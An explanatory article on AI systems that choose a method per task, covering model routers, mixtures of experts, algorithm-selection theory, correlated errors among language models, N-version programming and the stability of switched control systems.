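# AI systems that choose a processing method for each task, and what this does to their reliability

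## What it means for an AI system to choose its method

Many AI systems can process an input in more than one way and choose a method for each task. A chat service may send an easy question to a small model and a hard one to a large model. A single neural network may pass each word through a different small set of its internal parts, and an assistant adding up a bill may work in prose or use a calculator. Engineers build systems this way mostly to save computing power. Some also expect more consistent answers, and they often cite the brain, where separate regions specialise in faces, colour or motion. Most of the research is recent. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies, 81% of which had appeared in 2025 or 2026.

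### One request from start to finish

*DocMIDE* (Wang, Wong and Tang, 2026), a study of how small models extract figures from documents, includes a shop receipt with ten items priced from $1.70 to $38.46. Asked for the total, a small model that had learned from worked solutions copied all ten prices correctly, added them in a single line of prose and answered 192.95. The correct total is $191.95.

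Such a system can work in prose, write and run a short program, or use a calculator. *ARCHER* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model writes a calculator call containing the numbers, separate software does the arithmetic exactly, and the result is added to the text before the model continues. These three methods make up the *pool*, the set from which the system can choose. The operator may restrict the pool. The data company Snowflake, for example, lets its system pick only among models that the customer has approved, according to Business Today's *Snowflake claims 3x token efficiency from AI model routing*.

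The *selector* is the component that decides which method handles each task. A *router* is a selector that chooses between models, or between parts inside one network.

If the selector picks the calculator for the receipt, the model still has to read ten prices off an image and enter them into the call, and using a calculator doesn't prevent errors in that step. On another document in the same study, a model had to subtract 63,000 from 70,000 but instead subtracted 9,000 from 9,700, correctly getting 700. A calculator would have given the same wrong answer because the model would have entered the wrong numbers.

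Once the method has run, the system may check the result before returning it. Checks work best where an answer is easier to verify than to find. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, planted 200 wrong solutions in an algebra program, and checks such as putting the solution back into the equation caught all 200. A receipt has no comparably easy check, so the system has to add the prices again or compare the answer with a printed total, if there is one. When a check rejects or blocks the first method, the system can switch to a second, called its *fallback*. For the receipt, this might be a larger model that reads the image again.

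### When the system chooses

The simplest systems choose a method before any work begins, based only on the request and sometimes the price and speed of each model. They make only one attempt. In the review by Mai and colleagues, 63% of the studies of choosing between models used the text of the query, or a numerical summary of it, as a signal, and 32% used a model's output or its confidence.

A system that chooses its method after a first attempt has an actual answer to judge. In what Moslem and Kelleher (2026) call a cascade, in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a small, fast model answers first, and the system passes the task to a larger one only if the answer looks inadequate. On hard tasks, the first attempt is wasted. A wrong answer can also look adequate, just as a receipt total of 192.95 looks as plausible as 191.95, and the task then never reaches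 the larger model.

During a long task, a system can change its choice along the way. Shivam's *AI agents are changing how companies choose* describes Switchyard, a router from the chip maker NVIDIA, using the example of a program that fixes software bugs. A strong model studies the code, a smaller one writes the changes, and the system then runs tests. If the tests fail with a messy error, the system returns to the strong model. Router-R1, one of the systems in *LLMRouter* (2026), uses a language model as the selector. This model reasons about the question, and whenever it lacks some knowledge, it sends a query to another model by name, reads the reply and continues.

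### The four levels of choice

Selectors work at very different scales, from a fraction of a word to a whole job.

The most fine-grained choice happens inside a *mixture of experts*, a neural network in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. These sub-networks are called *experts*, but nobody assigns them a subject, so they don't necessarily specialize in one. Mai and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese language model, as an example. Its router scores the experts for each token, adjusts the scores to spread the work evenly, and picks the experts with the highest adjusted scores. An expert can therefore be chosen partly because it was underused.

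Some AI systems choose how long to reason. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude models evaluate each request and decide whether to reason before answering, and how much. The model makes this choice itself, so there is no separate selector that an outsider could inspect or replace. AWS's guide to the feature, also titled *Adaptive thinking*, rates it above a fixed reasoning budget, though AWS sells access to the models.

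A system can also choose between whole models, as ChatGPT began to do with GPT-5 in 2025. In October 2026, the internet company Cloudflare released a similar system, Auto Router, for public testing. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that a classifier scores each request on its complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, and that the router uses these scores to choose a model. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 alone, which may make it a good bargain, but its success rate was ten points lower.

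The last level is the choice of a tool or algorithm. *Atlas* (2026) presents a system that picks the model and the tool together, since a tool may suit one model better than another. Training a model to decide when to use a tool can reduce its accuracy on some tasks. Mohsenvand trained a small model to call an exact arithmetic procedure whenever a reply needed one. The model stayed within 2 points of the original on instruction-following and general knowledge, but lost 5.8 points on new grade-school word problems.

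One request can pass through all four levels. A router picks a model, which then sets the length of its reasoning and calls a calculator. If the model is a mixture of experts, a second router inside it picks which experts process each token the model reads or writes.

### Choosing a method or combining several

Choosing a method differs from using an ensemble, which runs every method and merges the answers. An ensemble would add up the receipt in prose, by program and by calculator, and return the total on which at least two agreed. This takes three times as much computation as running one method, but there is no selector that could fail. If one method gets the total wrong, the other two can outvote it, whereas a system that ran only that method would return the wrong total. Mai and colleagues leave ensembles out of their review because they have no step that selects which method to run.

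A mixture of experts involves both choosing and blending, because the router picks a few sub-networks and the network then adds up their outputs. Designs that select discrete units, without blending across the whole pool, account for 70% of the studies of experts inside networks, 83% of those on choosing between models and 91% of those on dividing work among several AI agents.

### What a selector has to beat

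A selector earns its place only if the system does better with it than without it. The baseline is the *best single method*, the one member of the pool with the highest average score, used for every task. The upper limit is the *oracle*, an imaginary selector that knows in hindsight which members of the pool answer each task correctly. The difference in accuracy between the oracle and a real selector is the *oracle gap*. (The general problem of matching algorithms to tasks dates from 1976, when the computer scientist John Rice formulated it.)

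In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 1,113 problems of 40 kinds, including arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. The models solved 17.2% by reasoning in prose, 17.4% by writing a program and tracing it in text without running it, and 48.8% when the same program was run on a computer. These scores are low because the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or old by late 2026. Tracing succeeded where running failed in only 1.6% of cases. Compared with running every program, a selector that always chose correctly between tracing and running would therefore gain 1.6 points, while one that chose at random would lose almost 16.

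With a pool like that, a selector can improve results only a little but can make them much worse. Selection is more likely to help when the members fail on different tasks, and Moslem and Kelleher conclude from their survey that well-designed routers can then outperform even the strongest model in the pool. But the strongest model keeps improving too. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, got 217 of 220 long sums and products right, and its three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A calculator would improve its accuracy very little on a ten-line receipt.

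### Reliability as four measurements

AI systems are usually judged by their average accuracy, which hides a lot. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, using standards borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They deliberately keep accuracy out of these scores, because a capable system can be erratic and a weak one can be dependable within its limits. That separation is too strict for judging a selector, since a system that failed every task every time would get full marks for consistency of outcome. It is fairer to judge a selector on four measurements together.

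*Average accuracy* is the share of all tasks that the system gets right. *Accuracy on the worst-served kind of task* is the share it gets right of the kind it handles worst. Suppose nine requests in ten are receipts, which a system gets right 98% of the time, and the tenth is a currency conversion, which it gets right half the time. Its average accuracy is 93.2%, but it is useless to customers who need conversions. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) shows this pattern in a real router test. With Google's Gemini, routing accuracy on ordinary chat requests stayed at 88.89% in all four task setups. Across the whole test, the most severe losses were on specialist routes, such as the one for developers.

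*Stability* is how well accuracy holds up when the input or the mix of tasks changes. To measure it for changed inputs, Rabanser and colleagues reword the instructions without altering their meaning and divide the new accuracy by the old, capping the result at 1. A selector adds a risk because it might send "add these up" and "what do I owe?" to different methods. A changed mix can lower average accuracy even if the system handles each kind of task exactly as before. If conversions in the example above grew to half of all requests, the average would fall from 93.2% to 74%. Both kinds of change are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between a system's training tasks and the tasks it receives in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of AI agents vary with the sample of tasks and their difficulty, so a selector that leads on one benchmark may not lead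 on another.

The last measurement is whether *failures can be foreseen and noticed*. A system that reports 80% confidence should be right in about 80% of such cases, and its confidence should be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors fail this test because they were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones. Mohsenvand calls such errors silent. A fallback helps with them only if an independent check detects them.

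### The dispute

One side holds that matching methods to tasks makes a system more robust, and that separate parts keep a fault from spreading. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) proposes separate modules for vision, sound and language under a routing controller, modelled on the brain's specialised regions. Luthra argues that a failure in one module "does not destabilize the whole". The paper's experiment, however, measured how stable certain features inside a language model were, not how the other modules behave when one fails. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) comes closer to testing separation. It compares brain-inspired networks and attributes a gain in performance to physically separate experts, which cannot interfere with one another, but the designer must know before training how the tasks divide.

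The opposing claim is that the selector adds a point of failure. Even if every module works perfectly, the system can err by sending a task to the wrong one. Shivam gives the example of a request that looks simple but contains an unusual edge case, and adds that a routing policy can become outdated when the models behind it change. *LatentRouter* (2026), which introduces a router, cautions that routers do not guarantee correctness or safety and recommends fallbacks to stronger models. Fallbacks can also cause problems. *ContinuityBench* (2026) examines services that switch to a second provider when the first one fails, and finds that a retry routine that is harmless against a large provider can overwhelm a smaller one that limits its traffic.

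Both claims can be true of the same system, so the four measurements have to be kept separate. Containment should show up as better accuracy on the worst-served tasks and smaller losses under distribution shift. A faulty selector shows up as tasks that the system got wrong but some member of the pool would have solved. In the review by Mai and colleagues, three quarters of the studies on choosing between models describe misrouting, poor calibration or a weak routing signal as a problem, but this figure doesn't measure how often these problems occur. The favourable results also need care, because the reviewers judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk of bias, in some cases because the new method had a larger budget or pool than its rival, and only a quarter gave repeated runs or error margins.

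## Theory of choosing one method per task

The standard statement of the problem is in Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a Purdue University technical report that appeared in print the following year. It applies to any kind of method, including language models and calculators as well as the conventional algorithms of the 1970s.

### Rice's formulation

Rice's model has four components: the problems, the algorithms that might solve them, a measure of performance such as accuracy or running time, and a set of features. Features are numbers that a program can compute from a problem before solving it. For a shop receipt, they might be the number of lines and the sharpness of the image. In the diagram of the model in *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012), a survey of the field, the selector receives only the features and returns one algorithm. The aim is to find the selector with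 the best average performance:

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m\big(x,\; s(f(x))\big)\,\big]$$

Here x is a task drawn from the mix of tasks D, f(x) is its features, s(f(x)) is the method that the selector s picks, and m is how well that method does on x. E is the average over D. COSEAL's reference page *Algorithm Selection* has the same objective but gives the selector the whole task rather than only its features.

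Most of the problems with selection follow from the formula. It averages over D, so the best selector for one mix of tasks may be a poor one for another. Tasks with identical features always get the same method, even if they need different ones. A selector can also improve its average by doing better on a common kind of task and worse on a rare one, unless the designer builds a penalty for that into m.

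*Algorithm Selection for Search* cites a 2003 proof by Guo that the problem of finding s* is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can solve every case. In practice, selectors learn from records of how each method did on past tasks. The survey notes that a selector that generalises well may be a better choice than the one with the highest score.

### Portfolios of logic solvers

Selection had an early success with satisfiability problems, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and a solver must either find values that meet all the conditions or show that none exist. Planning, scheduling and the checking of software can all be put in this form. Solvers vary a lot in what they are good at. In the tests by Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, a solver called Eureka handled 84% of the problems from industry but only 40%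 of the randomly generated ones. Another, March_dl04, handled 42% and 85%. (These are shares of the problems that at least one of seven solvers could finish within 20 minutes.)

SATzilla is a selector for such solvers. Most versions begin by running two solvers for a few seconds each, which is enough to solve the easy problems. SATzilla then computes 48 features, such as the number of variables and the ratio of conditions to variables, uses them to predict how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If computing the features takes more than a minute, SATzilla skips the prediction and runs a backup solver chosen in advance. If the selected solver crashes, SATzilla runs the one with the next shortest predicted time.

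In the 2007 SAT Competition, which drew more than 30 solvers, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. On a mixed collection of problems, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds of computing time, against 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20% more problems within the time limit than any single solver. On industrial problems alone, it reduced computing time by only 23%, and for 15.5% of those problems the features took too long to compute, so the backup solver was used. Xu and colleagues also found that removing a solver from the pool can improve the results, because the predictions are imperfect and each extra solver is another that the selector can wrongly pick. The version for random problems kept three of the seven solvers.

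Portfolios did well enough that the SAT Competition banned them for some years, to put the attention back on individual solvers, according to Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*. Researchers then held competitions for the selectors themselves, covering SAT and a range of other problems. The score was the share of the distance between the best single method and the oracle that a selector left open:

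$$r = \frac{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{selector}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{single}}}$$

A selector scores 0 if it matches the oracle, 1 if it matches the best single method, and above 1 if it does worse than that method. The winners in 2015 and 2017 scored 0.37 and 0.38, so they closed a little under two thirds of the gap between the best single method and the oracle. The two worst entries in 2017 scored 2.10 and 2.51, which means their users would have been much better off with the best single method.

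Even the winning scores can be misleading. Lindauer and colleagues reran the 2017 winner 1,500 times on one set of problems, changing only the random numbers it used. Fewer than 1% of the runs did as well as its competition run, and with its median score on that set it would have come third overall. The 2015 winner had an average rank of 1.4 on SAT but only 6.5 out of 8 on everything else. The oracle can be misleading too, because some solvers make random choices as they search. If each solver has run only once, the oracle's score benefits from every lucky run, which no selector could have predicted. The same caution applies to language models, whose answers usually vary from one attempt to the next.

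A wrong choice of method also does less harm in SAT. A poorly chosen solver typically fails by running out of time, which the system can detect, and a proposed solution is easy to check. A language model, by contrast, often gives a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

### Two methods and two types of task

A small example shows when a selector is worth using. Method A solves 90% of type-1 tasks and 50% of type-2 tasks. Method B solves 60% of type-1 tasks and 80% of type-2 tasks. Type 1 makes up 70% of all tasks, and type 2 makes up the other 30%. The example treats each task as independent, so it leaves out the harm that repeated switching can do in a system that runs continuously.

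In a simple example, 70% of tasks are type 1 and 30% are type 2. Method A solves 90% of type 1 tasks and 50% of type 2 tasks, while method B solves 60% of type 1 and 80% of type 2. Using A for everything solves 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78% of tasks. Using B for everything solves 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%, so A is the better single method. A selector that always identified the type correctly would use A for type 1 and B for type 2, and would solve 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87%.

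Real selectors make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the selector identifies the type correctly, and assume it is the same for both types. A type-1 task then goes to A with probability q and to B otherwise, so the system solves 90q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 30q per cent of type 1. By the same reasoning it solves 50 + 30q per cent of type 2. Weighted by the mix, the total is

0.7 × (60 + 30q) + 0.3 × (50 + 30q) = 57 + 30q.

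This equals A's 78% when q is 0.70. A selector that recognises the type two times out of three scores 77%, so the system would do better without it.

At the break-even point, q = 0.70, the selector correctly labels 21% of all tasks as type 2 (0.3 × 0.7) and wrongly labels another 21% as type 2 (0.7 × 0.3). A type 2 label is then right half the time. Sending a wrongly labelled task to B loses as much as sending a correctly labelled one gains, so using B does not improve the average. Below 0.70, most tasks labelled type 2 are really type 1. A designer who knew this would ignore the label and send everything to A, so a weak selector lowers the average only if the designer overestimates its accuracy.

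The break-even point also depends on how much better the right method is than the wrong one. In the example, the gap is 30 points for both types. If B solved only 55% of type 2, 5 points more than A, perfect sorting would raise the total from 78% to just 79.5%, and the selector would need a q above 0.93 to improve on 78%. Lindauer and colleagues make the same point about real solvers, where the harm from a wrong choice ranges from almost none when all the methods do about equally well to very large when all but one fail.

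### What the selector does to reliability

Average accuracy is one of the four measurements, and the example gives different results on some of the others. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved for each task type and for two mixes of tasks.

| System | Type 1 | Type 2 | Mix 70/30 | Mix 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 50 | 78 | 62 |
| B alone | 60 | 80 | 66 | 74 |
| Selector, q = 0.9 | 87 | 77 | 84 | 80 |
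| Selector, q = 0.5 | 75 | 65 | 72 | 68 |
| Perfect sorting by type | 90 | 80 | 87 | 83 |

With q = 0.9, the selector raises the average by 6 points over A alone and raises the worst-served type by 27 points, from 50% to 77%. It lowers type 1 by 3 points, because it sends one in ten of those tasks to the weaker method. Even a selector that guesses the type by tossing a coin reaches 65% on type 2, which is better than A, although its average is 6 points lower than A's. So when q is between 0 and 0.70, the selector makes the system worse on average but better for the people it serves worst. An operator has to decide whether to prioritize the average or the worst-served type. Rice's objective is an average, so it favors average performance unless someone changes it.

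The good selector is also more stable than A alone. If the mix flips, so that 30% of tasks are type 1 and 70% are type 2, A's accuracy falls from 78% to 62%, while the selector's falls from 84% to 80%. A's accuracy differs by 40 points between the types and the selector's by only 10, so moving 40% of the tasks from type 1 to type 2 lowers A's accuracy by 16 points and the selector's by 4.

This protection depends on the selector still recognising the task types. A change in the mix often brings unfamiliar tasks, which may confuse the selector as well. If q drops to 0.5 when the mix flips, the selector scores 68%. That is below the 74% of B, now the best single method, but above the 62% of A, which an operator who had chosen A before the shift would still be running. Whether the selector made the system more robust therefore depends on whether it is compared with a fixed choice based on old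 data or one made with knowledge of the new mix.

### The part of the oracle's score that is out of reach

Perfect sorting by type solves 87% of tasks. The oracle can do better because it chooses based on each method's outcome on the individual task, so it fails only when both methods fail. Suppose that A and B fail independently within each type. On type 1, A fails on 10% of tasks and B on 40%, so both fail on 4% and the oracle solves 96%. On type 2, A fails on 50% and B on 20%, so both fail on 10% and the oracle solves 90%. Across the 70/30 mix, the oracle solves 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 90 = 94.2%.

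The extra 7.2 points come from type-1 tasks that A gets wrong and B gets right (4.2 points) and type-2 tasks that B gets wrong and A gets right (3 points). A selector whose only input is the task type can't distinguish these exceptions from other tasks of the same type. If it sends some type-1 tasks to B, each has a 60% chance of success instead of 90%. Its best option is to use the stronger method for every task of a type, which gives 87%. Going higher requires features that vary within a type and are related to which method will fail.

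A large oracle gap may mean that the selector is bad, or that nobody has features that would allow a better one. In the example with q = 0.9, the selector is 10.2 points below the oracle, but better recognition of types could recover only 3 of them. Under the scoring rule of the selection competitions, a selector that never mistook a type would still leave 44% of the measured gap unclosed (7.2 of 16.2 points).

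The 94.2% figure also depends on assuming that the two methods fail independently. With the same four success rates, the oracle could score anything from 87% to 100%. It scores 100% if the two methods never fail on the same task, and 87% if the stronger method for each type solves everything the weaker one solves. The latter nearly happened when Tong and colleagues compared running programs with tracing them in text. The potential gain from choosing therefore depends on how often both methods fail on the same task, which can't be calculated from success rates alone.

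### Programs written independently

The best-known test of the assumption that methods fail on different inputs is forty years old. It comes from N-version programming, in which some engineers of critical software had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions, and took the majority's output. This is a form of ensemble, but it needs the assumption to hold, as a selector does.

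Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 cases in which two or more failed.

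The shared mistakes were mostly errors of understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them.

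One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose 10% of tasks are hard, and two methods each fail on half of the hard tasks and 1% of the easy ones, with failures independent within each group. Each method then fails on 5.9% of all tasks. If their failures were independent across all tasks, both would fail on 0.35% of them, but both actually fail on 2.5%, about seven times as many. In the two-method example above, joint failures are instead rarer than independence would give, 5.8% of tasks rather than 7.5%, because A is weak where B is strong. A selector needs methods whose strengths differ in this way, and developing them separately doesn't guarantee that.

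Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and the researchers disputed their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. From their study of one small program, the researchers concluded that the technique may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it was useless.

A repetition of the experiment with AI supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On the million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check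 whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs computed the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but not those caused by a fault that two of the three shared.

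### Shared errors among language models

Language models in a pool have much in common because they learn from overlapping text and their developers often use similar designs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A pool of the most accurate models may therefore be less varied than its list of suppliers suggests.

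Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research, on different questions, usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters.

Agreement on a wrong answer harms voting most. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that no way of combining the answers without outside information can close this gap, a broader claim than its test of a simple majority vote supports.

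Shared errors also weaken checks and fallbacks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than itself. A system that uses a second model to decide whether the first one's answer is good enough will miss the errors that the two models share.

A selector can't be right on a task when every model is wrong, whether or not the models give the same wrong answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) derives a limit from this. If all the models in the pool are wrong together on a fraction β of tasks, no system that returns one model's answer can be right on more than 1 − β of them. The limit also applies to voting and cascades, but not to a system that writes a new answer from several models' answers.

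Developers usually look at the correlation between pairs of models instead, but Chen proves that β can't be calculated from these correlations when there are three or more models. For example, consider two arrangements of three models and four equally common groups of tasks. In the first, all three models fail on one group, and a different single model fails on each of the other groups. In the second, all three succeed on one group, and a different pair fails on each of the other groups. In both arrangements, each model fails on half of all tasks and any two fail together on a quarter, so the pairwise correlations are identical, but the oracle solves 75% of tasks in the first and 100% in the second.

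Chen then measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best single model solved 83.6% and the oracle 94.8%, so perfect selection could have gained 11.2 points. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of problems. The exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain because it rests on just 17 problems, but a similar excess appeared on harder mathematics and on programming tasks.

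On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, at least one model got practically every question right. When the models had to answer the same questions in their own words, they all failed on 10. In a big enough pool, some model will usually guess the right option, which raises the oracle score. Oracle scores from multiple-choice tests, including the 98.4% for Colombian law, therefore probably overstate what a selector could achieve.

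The makeup of the pool matters more than its size. Chen found that voting among three different models of similar accuracy beat voting among three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. When the models differed in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model alone, because the weaker models outvoted it. A selector can avoid that problem by ignoring the weaker models, but only if its features indicate when one of them is right and the best model is wrong. Chen's routers, trained on the text of the questions, captured almost none of the possible gain, which suggests that a question's wording carries little of that information.

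## Theory of switching repeatedly while a system runs

When a selector keeps switching methods during one continuous process, the process can fail even if each method works well alone. This risk doesn't arise when the selector chooses only once per task. Control engineers have studied the problem for decades in machines such as aircraft, where a controller measures the machine's state many times a second and corrects it. They call a system stable if it settles back to rest after a disturbance, a narrower meaning than the stability measured for AI systems above. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that switching between stable systems can cause instability, and that well-chosen switching can sometimes stabilise systems that are unstable on their own.

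### Two stable systems that make an unstable one

The standard example, usually credited to the engineer Michael Branicky, appears in TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides. The state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, which fix a point on a plane, and the system is at rest when both are zero. The point moves according to dx/dt = Ax, where A is one of two matrices:

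$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In both matrices the entries of −1 pull the point towards rest, and the other two entries make it circle clockwise. Without the pull, A₁ would keep 10x₁² + x₂² constant, so the point would follow an ellipse √10 (about 3.16) times as tall as it is wide. A₂ would keep x₁² + 10x₂² constant, giving the same ellipse on its side. The pull is weak compared with the circling, so the ellipse shrinks by only 18% during a full turn, which takes about 0.2 units of time. Under either matrix alone, the point therefore spirals in to rest.

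Suppose a selector uses A₁ in quadrants 2 and 4 (top left and bottom right) and A₂ in quadrants 1 and 3. The table tracks a point that starts on the horizontal axis, 1 unit to the right of rest.

| Turn completed | Matrix just used | Distance with switching | Distance with A₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter | A₁ | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| One half | A₂ | 9.05 | 0.91 |
| Three quarters | A₁ | 27.2 | 2.72 |
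| Full | A₂ | 82.0 | 0.82 |

In the first quarter turn, A₁ carries the point from the narrow side of its tall ellipse to the far end. This would multiply the distance by 3.16, but the pull reduces the factor to 3.01. If A₁ stayed in use, the next quarter turn would bring the point back to the narrow side. The selector instead switches to A₂, whose ellipse is narrow where the point now is, so the point moves outwards again. The selector always switches before the point can move back in, and after one full turn the distance has grown 82-fold.

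If the selector swaps the two matrices, every quarter turn runs from the far end of an ellipse to its narrow side. The distance then falls to less than 1% of its starting value in one turn, much faster than under either matrix alone. The same two systems can therefore give a very good or disastrous result depending only on the switching rule, and testing them separately cannot show which it will be.

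### What prevents the instability

One remedy is to choose systems that are stable under any switching rule. The usual proof relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a score that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves. For A₁, one such score is 10x₁² + x₂², and for A₂, it is x₁² + 10x₂². A *common Lyapunov function* is a single score that falls under every system in the pool. If one exists, the combined system settles however often and in whatever order the selector switches. Conversely, according to TU Delft's slides, any pool that is stable under all switching has a common Lyapunov function. A₁ and A₂ can't have one, since one way of switching between them makes the state grow.

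Finding a common function can be difficult. Engineers usually look for a quadratic one, whose lines of equal score are ellipses, because computers can search for these efficiently. The slides include a pair of systems that is stable under all switching but has no common quadratic function, so a failed search doesn't prove that switching is dangerous. In one easy case, Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, show that a pool of stable linear systems always has a common quadratic function if any two of their matrices give the same product in either order.

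The second remedy is to switch less often. The *dwell time* is the shortest time allowed between two switches. If every system in the pool is stable and linear, like the two above, a long enough dwell time keeps the combination stable too. We can calculate one for the example. While A₁ runs, its score falls by a factor of e²ᵗ in time t, and A₂'s score falls at the same rate while A₂ runs. At any point on the plane, one score is at most ten times the other. Switching from one system's score to the other's can therefore raise the score by a factor of ten at most, and the new system more than reverses this increase if it runs until e²ᵗ exceeds 10. That takes 1.15 units of time, or nearly six full turns. A dwell time only slightly shorter can fail, because a selector that switched every 23 quarter turns (1.14 units) would still make the distance grow by about 1% per switch.

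The waiting time between switches only has to be long enough on average. Lin and Antsaklis define an average dwell time τ by requiring that the number of switches up to time t never exceed N₀ + t/τ, where N₀ is an allowance for bursts of quick switching. A large enough τ guarantees that the system eventually settles, but it may first move far from rest. Four quick switches are enough to produce the 82-fold growth in the table, and the system then needs about 4.4 units of time without switching to return to where it started. This guarantee therefore does not protect a machine that breaks at ten times its normal load.

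A third remedy uses separate thresholds for switching out and switching back, which engineers call *hysteresis*. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly. If it turns the heating on at 19 and off at 21, the temperature has to change by two degrees between switches, which takes time. This is why lecture notes by Peet treat hysteresis as a source of dwell-time limits. Separate thresholds guarantee some minimum time between switches, but that time may be too short for stability. In the earlier example, the selector switches only when the point reaches an axis, so its switches are always a quarter turn apart. That takes 0.05 units of time, far less than the 1.15 units that stability requires.

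When the switching rule is fixed in advance, engineers can show that a system is safe by proving less. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives each system its own Lyapunov function and compares that function's score when the selector returns to the system with its score when the selector last left. If the score is always lower on return, the state stays within bounds. The quadrant rule fails this test because A₁'s score rises about 90-fold each time A₂ is in use. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (1995), Branicky analysed an aircraft control system that switches between two conventional controllers. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation, and Branicky proved it for a realistic set of cases.

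Testing can't always replace such a proof. For systems with two state variables, like the one above, it is enough to check each fixed choice, each fixed blend of the systems and every repeating switching pattern. In *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, Morris (2025) proved that these checks are not enough for systems with four or more variables. The counterexample combines two copies of a two-variable system, each of which fails to settle only under one repeating pattern. The copies' speeds differ by an irrational factor, so no repeating pattern can keep both from settling, but a pattern that never repeats can. Under that pattern, the combined system neither settles nor grows without limit, even though it settles under every repeating pattern.

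### The Simplex architecture

The remedies described so far require equations for every system in the pool, and engineers seldom have usable ones for a large neural network. The *Simplex architecture*, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, needs them only for the machine and one simple controller. It grew out of work in the 1990s on replacing control software while a plant keeps running, described in Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's report *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Sha's best-known paper on the architecture, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), argues, according to a summary by Foo, that reliability depends less on having diverse components than on having a simple, reliable core that covers the critical functions. This avoids the main weakness of N-version programming, its reliance on independent failures.

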